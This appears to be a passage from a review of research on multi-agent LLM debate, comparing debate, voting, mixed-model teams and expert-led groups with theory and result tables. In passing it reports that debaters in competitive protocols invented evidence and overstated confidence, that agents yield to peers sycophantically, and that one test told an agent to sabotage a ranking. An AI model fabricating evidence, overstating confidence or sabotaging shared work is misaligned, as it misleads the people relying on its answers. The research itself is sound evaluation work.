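Under log loss, predicting from the message M instead of the input C raises the lowest achievable expected loss by I(Y;C|M), the term from the proof of the data processing inequality. If agents pass a message along a chain, the increases from each step add up, and no later agent can restore what an earlier one left out.

Ao and colleagues tested such chains on 200 four-option questions from MMLU. In the three-agent version, the first agent read the question and was told to write an analysis without answering. The second reasoned about the options from that analysis, and the third chose a letter from the second agent's text. Neither of the later agents saw the question. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.7% alone, 41.2% in a chain of two, 43.5% in a chain of three and 22.5% in a chain of five, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

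These instructions made heavy losses likely, because the first agent could not pass on its answer and did not have to repeat the options. On a subset of 50 questions, three-agent chains scored 75.2% when they passed on four probabilities and 58.1% when they passed on prose. The experiment shows how much an unsuitable message can lose, but it is poor evidence about debates in which every agent rereads the question.

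The paper's October 2026 version studies coordinators that can go back to the source records and shows that messages of equal length can leave out very different amounts of what the coordinator needs. Suppose two providers each have one free slot, numbered from 00 to 99, and a coordinator must find out whether the slots match. Each provider's agent may send one digit. If both send the first digit and the digits agree, ten matching slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten record checks. If one agent sends the first digit and the other sends the second, only one matching slot is possible, and two checks are always enough.

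### Reading the input as well as the messages

The chains did badly because the final agent had only M. An ideal reader with both C and M can never do worse than with C alone, because it can ignore the messages and use the same rule it would have applied to C. This holds for any messages, including false ones.

If the agents wrote their messages using only C, the messages don't change the ideal probability, so the reader's best possible score stays the same. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this for debates of any length in which the agents' private evidence adds nothing to the shared input. Messages can improve the best possible score if an agent has evidence that the reader lacks.

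Ao and colleagues illustrate the value of new evidence with questions about 200 fictional entities. A single GPT-4.1 mini agent scored 82.7% when it could look the entities up and 24.3% when it could not. On the MMLU questions, its accuracy was lower with access to Wikipedia (87.2%) than without it (90.7%), although an ideal reader would never do worse with an optional source. Wikipedia may not have caused the drop, because the prompt that offered it also left out the instruction to think step by step.

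In most debates, every agent rereads the question in each round. If the agents were ideal readers, a single agent would be exactly as accurate as such a debate. The theory therefore can't explain why real debates sometimes lower accuracy, which must result from how models use what they read.

### What the argument leaves out

An ideal reader draws every conclusion that the input supports, without effort. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so an ideal reader who sees the number also knows its factors. The hint "try 83" therefore adds no information in the technical sense, but it would save most people a lot of work, because checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is much easier than finding the factors.

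The October version by Ao and colleagues separates the two effects. If H is everything that a system has read so far, its chance of error is

V(H) + e(H)

where V(H) is the lowest error that H allows and e(H) is the extra error from using H imperfectly. Discussion of a shared input can't lower V, but it may lower e. New evidence can lower V.

Self-consistency also works only by lowering e. Five samples from one model contain no more information about the answer than the question does, yet voting on them clearly raised average accuracy in the tests from *Debate or Vote*. The information argument therefore doesn't prove that debate is useless, since it applies equally to voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the argument also doesn't establish whether debate or self-consistency is better at equal token use, which only experiments can show.

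Real models sometimes fail to use even their own reasoning. Tran and Kiela looked for this in the MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly either as a single agent or as a sequential group, but not both. Only the group was right on 72 questions, and in nine of these the single agent had written the correct answer in its reasoning but then given a different one. The group made the same mistake in 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right. Another agent might catch such errors, but passing material between agents also creates more chances to make them.

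### When the single agent uses its context badly

Models often use long or cluttered inputs badly. In the study by Hou and colleagues, for example, medical texts made a single agent worse at predicting deaths, even though an ideal reader could have ignored them.

Tran and Kiela add this weakness to their theory. Let α measure the damage, with α = 0 for perfect use of the context, and let C_α be the damaged version of the context that the single agent effectively works from. As α rises, C_α loses more of the original, so the lowest achievable error cannot fall. The group's messages M, however, come from the original context C. By the data processing inequality, M is no more informative than C, but it could be more informative than C_α, so the messages may be the better source if the damage is severe enough.

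This requires the agents that write the messages to read C better than the single agent does, perhaps because each has a shorter text or a narrower question. If they all worked from the same damaged version, M would be made from C_α and the original inequality would apply again. If each agent misread the input differently, combining their readings could help, but so could asking one agent to read it several times.

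Tran and Kiela tested this prediction by damaging the model's reasoning. Qwen3-30B first wrote its reasoning about a MuSiQue question, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. A program then deleted words, replaced them with a mask symbol, replaced tokens with random ones, or inserted irrelevant sentences. The model read the damaged text and gave its final answer. Each table cell gives the single agent's accuracy, then the sequential group's, in percent. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential group 22.9%.

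| Damage | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (30%, 50%, 70%) | 24.5 / 22.1 | 21.6 / 21.9 | 22.9 / 21.5 |
| Masking (30%, 50%, 70%) | 23.4 / 22.1 | 22.3 / 22.3 | 22.0 / 23.1 |
| Random tokens (30%, 50%, 70%) | 24.3 / 21.7 | 23.1 / 22.3 | 20.0 / 22.5 |
| Irrelevant sentences (10, 20, 30) | 25.7 / 22.8 | 25.4 / 23.2 | 25.6 / 23.3 |

The single agent stayed ahead in eight of the twelve settings. The group had a clear lead only when random tokens replaced 70% of the reasoning. It was also ahead under heavy masking, but its 95% interval touches the single agent's.

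Tran and Kiela suggest that a structured group filters or stabilises damaged reasoning. Their other results point to a simpler explanation, that the group lost less accuracy because longer reasoning had helped it less to begin with. With only 100 thinking tokens, the single agent scored 20.0% on these questions and the group scored 22.0%. Raising the budget to 1,000 tokens added 6.0 points for the single agent and 0.9 for the group. Replacing 70% of the reasoning with random tokens returned both to roughly their 100-token scores.

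The tests also damaged only what the model had written about the question and left the question intact. They therefore provide little evidence about long patient records or large document collections, where the difficulty is finding the relevant facts in the input. The hospital study by Hou and colleagues is closer to that situation. In that study, a group recovered only part of the performance that the single agent lost when material was added.

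## Why do agents give up correct answers?

Agents tend to move toward the answers they read, whether or not those answers are right. A round of debate therefore corrects some mistakes and creates others, and accuracy falls when it creates more than it corrects.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tracks how agents' answers change during debate. Groups of three agents debated each question and revised their answers twice. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, and each group used either one model or a mix. The experiment used 100 questions each from MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and was repeated five times. Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and most agents that started out wrong stayed wrong.

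The table gives the accuracy of the group's majority vote, in percent, before and after debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
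| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA it fell for all ten groups, by an average of 3.4 points. The average fall on MMLU was the same, while accuracy on GSM8K rose by an average of 0.3 points. Many of these changes are small compared with the standard errors, which reach about 4 points, but chance is unlikely to explain why every group lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The results may differ between tests because an agent can check the steps of a mathematics solution, whereas a wrong argument about everyday knowledge can sound as plausible as a right one.

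### Why losses can outnumber corrections

These counts don't show that agents abandon right answers more readily than wrong ones. If most agents start out right, there are simply more right answers to lose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two explanations with a simple model. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the round changes that share by

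(1 − p)a − pb

This is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A group that starts at an accuracy of 0.60 gains 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or six percentage points. A group that starts at 0.90 loses six points, because 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to correct its answer as a right agent is to abandon one. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 0.75. The first goes from 0.60 to 0.66 and then 0.70, and the second from 0.90 to 0.84 and then 0.80.

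Debate can therefore lower the accuracy of strong agents even when they revise fairly sensibly. But that does not explain why weak agents lose accuracy. A single Mistral agent was right on 34% of the MMLU questions, and a group of three still lost 9.2 points. If the individual agents' accuracy fell along with the vote, b must have been at least about twice a. The GPT groups, by contrast, stayed at about 94% on GSM8K, so the two rates depend on the model and the task.

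An outside check on proposed changes, such as running a program's tests, raises the threshold. If the check accepts every change from wrong to right, the group that starts at 0.90 gains accuracy as long as the check accepts fewer than a third of the changes from right to wrong.

### How average accuracy can stay flat

The threshold model assumes that a and b don't depend on how many peers are right. If each agent instead copied a randomly chosen peer, a would equal p, b would equal 1 − p, and the threshold would always equal the group's current accuracy. Average accuracy would then not change in any group. *Debate or Vote* proves a similar result for agents that combine what they read with their own beliefs.

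In this model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of every answer it has read. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its chance of being right is 0.6. It then reads one answer from a peer that is also right with probability 0.6. A right answer moves its belief to 4/6, and a wrong one moves it to 3/6. The expected belief is

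0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it started.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. The debate process here is a martingale that resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. A single urn may end up mostly one colour, but the average share of each colour across many urns stays the same. Likewise, one debate may settle on the right answer and another on a wrong one, but the gains and losses cancel on average.

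The theorem requires that the peers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. In the example, a peer that was right 30% of the time would lower the expected belief to 0.55, and one that was right 90% of the time would raise it to 0.65. *Debate or Vote* also measured the average accuracy of five real agents from round to round and found that it barely changed.

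Debate can make the group's vote less accurate without making the average agent less accurate. Voting improves on a single agent only when agents make different mistakes, and agents that have read the same messages tend to make the same ones. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent is right 60% of the time, and their vote is right 68.3% of the time. If each agent then adds all five answers to its counts and answers again, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. If the agents came to agree on every question, the vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

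The theorem's main limitation is that its agents count answers and ignore reasons. It shows what happens if agents can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but not whether real agents can.

*Debate or Vote* also tests two rules meant to protect correct answers, using Qwen2.5-7B. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if that answer matched the previous round's majority. Under the second, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer. Over five rounds, the first rule raised debate's average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2%, and the second raised it to 75.8%. A vote before any discussion scored 76.9%, so the rules recovered most of the accuracy lost in debate but did not improve on the initial vote.

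Another version used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer, and it scored 82.9%. That score overstates what better judgment alone could achieve, because agents also kept correct answers they reached by luck in any round.

### Giving right answers more weight

Average accuracy no longer stays flat if right answers influence agents more than wrong ones do. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that state their confidence and weight one another's answers by it. Their expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

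In the earlier example, suppose a peer's right answer adds 2 to its count and a wrong one adds 1. The expected belief is then 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.629. If wrong answers added 2 and right ones added 1, the expected belief would be 0.571. Weighting answers by confidence therefore helps only when confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy, and language models often express high confidence in wrong answers.

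Zhu and colleagues tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. They rewarded agents for correct answers and for confidence scores that matched their correctness. Five agents then debated for five rounds. Across eight test sets, the trained debaters scored an average of 1.6 points above majority voting with Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 points above it with Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary debate scored 3.6 points below majority voting with Qwen and 1.6 points below it with Llama.

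The vote used five answers from the original model, while the debate used 25 from a model with extra training. A fairer comparison is with agents trained to choose the best answer but not rewarded for accurate confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. This supports using confidence in debate, but it doesn't show that the trained agents would beat a vote among their own independent answers.

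*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on an agent's ability to judge what it reads. In the paper's model, an agent adds counts from its own critique and from its peers' answers. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 adds one count from its critique, which favours the right answer 80% of the time, and one from a peer that is right 60% of the time. Its expected belief rises from 0.6 to (3 + 0.8 + 0.6)/7 = 0.629. If the critique were right only 60% of the time, the expected belief would stay at 0.6.

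The benefit shrinks over time because each new count is a smaller share of a growing total. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then declines.

Liu and colleagues train a model in this kind of judgment. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, then reads two of them and answers again. It earns a reward for each correct answer, in both first attempts and revisions. In one version, the two solutions contain the model's most common and second most common answers, in random order so that it can't succeed by always choosing the first. They report that training improved accuracy both in debate and alone, so part of the gain in debate may come from better first answers.

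### Do agents yield to their peers?

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, an agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when neither of the other two agents agreed. The size of this effect varied greatly between models and tests. According to the paper, Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu reported a similar effect in 2024 and called it the "tyranny of the majority". When most agents gave the same answer, the others tended to adopt it, right or wrong.

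One possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to favour answers that match someone else's view over correct ones. Researchers have mostly studied this in conversations with users, but it could also affect how agents treat one another. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested a prompt meant to counter it, which promised agents a fixed reward for each correct answer and told them to maximise the total. The number of right answers that agents abandoned did not fall significantly, and in many cases it rose. But this is a weak test of sycophancy, because the prompt does not help an agent that mistakes its peers' wrong answer for the correct one.

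The link between isolation and abandoned answers may also have a simpler explanation. If only one of three agents gives the right answer, the question is probably hard and the answer may be a lucky guess. The agent might have changed it even if it had seen no disagreement.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing debate with "reflection", in which agents reconsider a question for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers' responses. Each group consisted of three copies of the same small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). The agents answered once and then revised their answers three times.

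| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus initial vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers: debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Split groups that became unanimous and kept the initial majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Debate was slightly more accurate than the initial vote, although the gain for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used twelve responses per question, while the vote used only three. But in all three models, debate produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection did.

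Unanimous errors can become more common without making the majority vote less accurate. If two of three agents agree on a wrong answer and the third joins them, the result of the vote doesn't change. Unanimous errors are still risky because users may treat unanimity as a sign of reliability. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a larger increase in these errors in the MMLU-Pro test described earlier. The five agents were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered independently.

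Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters a group was worth. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

3/(1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This equals 3 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided them, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

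### What changes an agent's mind?

Agents that changed their answers had often settled on the new one before writing any reasons for it. Batra and colleagues showed this by forcing agents to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. When agents went on to change their answers in debate, the forced answer already matched the new one in 65% of cases for Qwen, 52% for Llama and 49% for Gemma. In reflection, the shares were 22%, 35% and 13%. The reasons an agent writes after changing its answer may therefore justify a choice it has already made.

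A peer's reasoning influences an agent more than the peer's final answer does. With Qwen, Batra and colleagues measured how much a message raised the odds that an agent would choose the peer's answer over its own. The final answer alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8, while the reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. Unlike the agents in the counting model, these agents therefore respond to arguments as well as to the number of votes, and an argument can be persuasive but wrong.

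The same text also had more influence when the prompt presented it as the agent's own earlier response than as a peer's. A peer's stated track record mattered more than its status. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This suggests that agents can use information about reliability, as confidence-weighted debate requires, if that information is accurate.

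Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the effect of message content differently, by replacing each message in the MMLU-Pro debates with one about an unrelated question. Accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 55.0%, too small a difference to show that the agents benefited from their peers' arguments.

Newer and larger models do not always give way to their peers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. The groups used GPT-5.6 models, sometimes together with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement with a peer in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choice matched their initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

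In a separate test, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the other. The opposed agent changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. However, agents that already agree have little reason to change, and survey questions have no right answers, so these results cannot show whether agents should have changed more often.

Having already given an answer may make an agent less likely to abandon it. When Qwen3.8-27B read only the question, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9%. The probability rose to 93.0% by its next turn, when the prompt also contained that answer. Qian attributes the increase to the act of stating an answer rather than to the debate.

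### When debate beats the initial vote

Following the majority cannot by itself make a debate less accurate than a vote, because if the initial majority always prevailed, both would return the same answer. Debate can gain or lose accuracy only when it overturns the vote's result. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, this happened in roughly 17% to 27% of the groups that began split and became unanimous.

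Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the questions into three groups:

- The vote is right on a share V of questions, and debate spoils a fraction L of these.
- The vote is wrong on a share H even though at least one agent has the right answer, and debate recovers a fraction R of these.
- No agent starts with the right answer on the remaining share N, and debate finds it on a fraction I of these.

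The gain from debate over the initial vote is then

HR + NI − VL

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the vote is right on 70, only a minority of agents has the right answer on 10, and no agent has it on 20. If debate corrects five of the 10 and one of the 20, it gains six correct answers. It then beats the vote only if it makes fewer than six of the 70 right answers wrong. A strong group can easily lose more than six, because the vote is already right on most questions and there are few where only a minority has the right answer.

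Zhao and colleagues treat the theorem from *Debate or Vote* as a special case in which agents have no way to favour the truth. Their results with Qwen2.5-3B fit that case, because debate improved little on the vote. With the newer Qwen3-4B and the same computation budget for both methods, debate averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 answers. This lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8 without one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points.

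Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the content of an argument by giving them either correct or incorrect reasoning of equal length, with all stated answers removed. Agents favoured the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the incorrect reasoning, which shows that content matters. It does not show that correct reasoning is more persuasive, because the same gap would appear if both kinds were equally persuasive and each moved agents toward its own conclusion.

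Three short messages in support of the right answer raised agents' average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% across two models and two sets of questions. These tests used only questions on which the agents' initial answers included both a right and a wrong one. In a real debate, however, nobody knows which answer to support.

A group can lose many right answers even as its vote becomes more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested four agents made by slightly altering the internal values of OLMo-3-7B. Before discussion, at least one agent had the right answer on 70.0% of 300 questions. After five rounds, that share fell to 59.3%, while the vote's accuracy rose from 55.3% to 58.3%. Debate turned some correct minorities into majorities, but on many other questions every agent that started with the right answer gave it up.

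## Does it matter which models are in the group?

Yes, and the evidence suggests that how accurate the models are matters more than how varied they are. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging or voting corrects few of them. Different models share fewer mistakes, but one of them is often weaker than the rest and may make the group less accurate. Mixing models has the best chance of helping when they are about equally accurate and make mistakes on different questions.

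### How shared errors limit a group

Suppose J agents forecast the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance s², and the errors of any two agents have correlation c. The variance of the summed errors is Js² + J(J − 1)cs², and dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

s²[c + (1 − c)/J]

If the errors are unrelated, three agents cut the variance by two-thirds. With c = 0.6, they cut it by only 27%, and no number of agents can cut it by more than 40%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) states the same limit in terms of independent agents. A group can never be equivalent to more than 1/c independent agents, which is about 1.7 when c is 0.6. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that every agent shares, so if all the forecasts are 0.1 too high, their average is also 0.1 too high.

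Votes have a similar limit. As one model gives more and more samples, the accuracy of their vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains. For different models, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate. Its model gives each agent a hidden score on every question, and an agent answers wrongly if its score falls below a cut-off. The scores have correlation ρ because some questions are harder for everyone. If each agent has accuracy α, the error rate of a very large group approaches

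Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and ρ = 0.6, even an unlimited number of agents would be wrong on 14% of questions.

The variance formula also shows when a weaker partner helps. Suppose one forecaster's errors have standard deviation s, another's have standard deviation ks, with k greater than 1, and the correlation between their errors is c. Their equal-weight average has error variance s²(1 + k² + 2ck)/4, which is lower than the stronger forecaster's s² only if k² + 2ck < 3. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging helps as long as the weaker forecaster's typical error is less than about 73% larger than the stronger one's. With c = 0.6, the limit is about 23%.

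### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 MMLU questions, using data from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

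The 60% can't be used as the correlation c in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, while c depends on how often their errors fall on the same questions. Two models that each miss 20% of questions independently will both miss 4%. Even if they picked the same wrong option on every one of those, the correlation between their errors would still be zero.

Voting works less well when models make the same mistakes, because the right answer is more likely to get the most votes when the wrong votes are split among several options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

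Using more accurate models doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies. Their regression for HELM predicts 74% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake, which would happen more often with accurate models.

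In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation between models' forecast errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. With that value for c, averaging three models' forecasts cuts the variance by about 15%. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so part of the correlation comes from the models being compared with the same outcomes. For example, two people who give every coin toss a probability of 0.5 have perfectly correlated errors, even though they share no mistake.

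Averaging can still help when forecasts are this highly correlated. Spiro's published scores, biases and correlations imply a Brier score of about 0.150 for the average of the three forecasts, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, so these scores are probably better than they would be on new questions.

### When one member knows more than the others

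*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tests whether a team can match its strongest member. Four agents answered alone, then discussed the question openly for four rounds, speaking in random order, and then voted. The researchers used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and a team of four different models for each benchmark. Some teams included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

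| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team | Team told the expert | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

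The paper's headline figure, a loss of 6.3% to 41.1%, compares the team with the last column rather than with its best member. That column is a very high standard because it also counts lucky guesses. On a four-option test, at least one of four agents guessing at random would be right on 68% of questions. The team scored only 0.5 to 2 points below its best member on four benchmarks, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 100 questions. On MATH-500, where two of the four members scored below 40% alone, the gap was 10.5 points.

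Discussion among these unequal models beat a simple vote on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored twice as high as the vote, because GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as any other model in the group and the vote gave its answers no extra weight. GPT-5 alone would have done just as well with far fewer calls.

The headline figure also comes from teams that were not told who the expert was. Teams that were told beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but the researchers used the answer key to identify the expert on each question, which no real system could do. A team that always followed the named expert would have matched the last column, so the teams often failed to use this information.

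Naming the expert helped much less on two survival exercises, in which teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a disaster. The researchers gave one agent the official expert's reasoning about every item. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are much weaker than the best models on the benchmark teams. The next table shows how far the rankings were from the official one, so lower numbers are better.

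| Exercise | Expert alone | Team | Team told the expert | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |

A group of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion alone does not explain the loss. In a third exercise, ranking election candidates, telling the group which member was the expert reduced the error from 6.1 to 4.6, but the expert alone had an error of 2.5. An expert also has only one of the four final votes, so it can't decide the answer unless others agree.

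In the transcripts, non-experts proposed compromises instead of deferring to the expert, such as moving an item partway towards the position they preferred. In the moon exercise, teams that compromised more had larger losses (r = 0.55), and teams that deferred more had smaller ones (r = −0.44), though these correlations don't prove that compromise caused the losses. The losses also grew as team size increased from two to eight agents. Compromise may protect a team from a bad member, since an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

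### Competition, consensus and collaboration

Unequal partners can do badly for a different reason: the protocol may give them the wrong goal. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compares three kinds of debate between two different models, with a judge that runs on the same model as one of the debaters:

- **Competitive.** Each debater defends an assigned answer and tries to win over the judge, which rewards persuasion whether or not the answer is right. Debaters in the tests invented evidence and overstated their confidence.
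- **Consensus-seeking.** The debaters try to agree. This rewards them for dropping a disagreement that the judge needed to hear about, and they often repeated each other's arguments.
- **Collaborative.** The debaters supply evidence that the other missed, concede correct points, name weaknesses in their own claims and state their confidence. A program checks that their quotations match the source exactly. They debate only if their first answers differ.

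The paper supports this ranking with game theory. A competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the messages give the judge no information, so competition alone does not guarantee improvement. But this is a worst case, and other studies have found competitive debates that did inform the judge. The result for collaboration also follows partly from how the paper defines collaborative debaters, as agents that try to give as much information about the truth as possible. Real models are only prompted to do this, so the experiments are more important evidence than the theory.

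The main test was to find errors in GPT-4's responses. It used the F2 score, a version of F1 that gives sensitivity (R) more weight than precision (P) and equals 5PR/(4P + R). The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. The model listed first also served as judge.

| Pair | Stronger model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
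| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama were close in ability, scoring 81.0 and 77.3 alone, and both gained from consensus-seeking and collaborative debate with each other. Mistral-Small scored only 62.4 alone. When paired with Mistral, GPT-4o-mini did worse than alone under every protocol, though it lost only 1.5 points in collaborative debate. Llama still gained 2.5 points from collaborative debate with Mistral, so a weaker partner isn't always harmful. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, by contrast, two Llama agents and a weaker Mistral agent became less accurate on all three tests after debate.

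The F2 score can reward a system for flagging too many responses. If 60% of the responses contained errors, flagging every one would score 88%, higher than anything in the table. The differences in F1 were smaller. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaboration scored 76.3%, consensus-seeking 76.1% and the better model alone 74.9%.

Extra computation does not seem to explain the F2 gain. Collaborative debate beat 14-sample self-consistency while using about the same number of tokens, and a vote across both models levelled off at about 82%, even with 28 calls. On GSM8K, however, two small models working together scored 90.6% with 16 calls, while Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 90.8% with the same number.

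### The case for mixing models

Zhang and colleagues proposed mixing different models as a remedy for the weak results of debates among copies of one model. Each time an agent speaks, their system picks GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random to write the response. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
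| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 2.7% to 8.2% from mixing two models, but they measure these against the average of the two single-model debates. Someone choosing a system would compare the mixture with the better of the two. By that standard, mixing gained 0.3 to 2.4 points in three methods and lost 1.7 points in AgentVerse.

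Even the best mixed debate did not clearly beat one model working alone. GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks with a single step-by-step answer, slightly above the best mixture's 76.7%. On the seven benchmarks that allow voting, it averaged 80.4% with self-consistency, compared with 80.0% for that mixture. But the mixed debate did not use the step-by-step instruction, which Zhang and colleagues found improved debates, so a mixture that used it might have beaten the single model.

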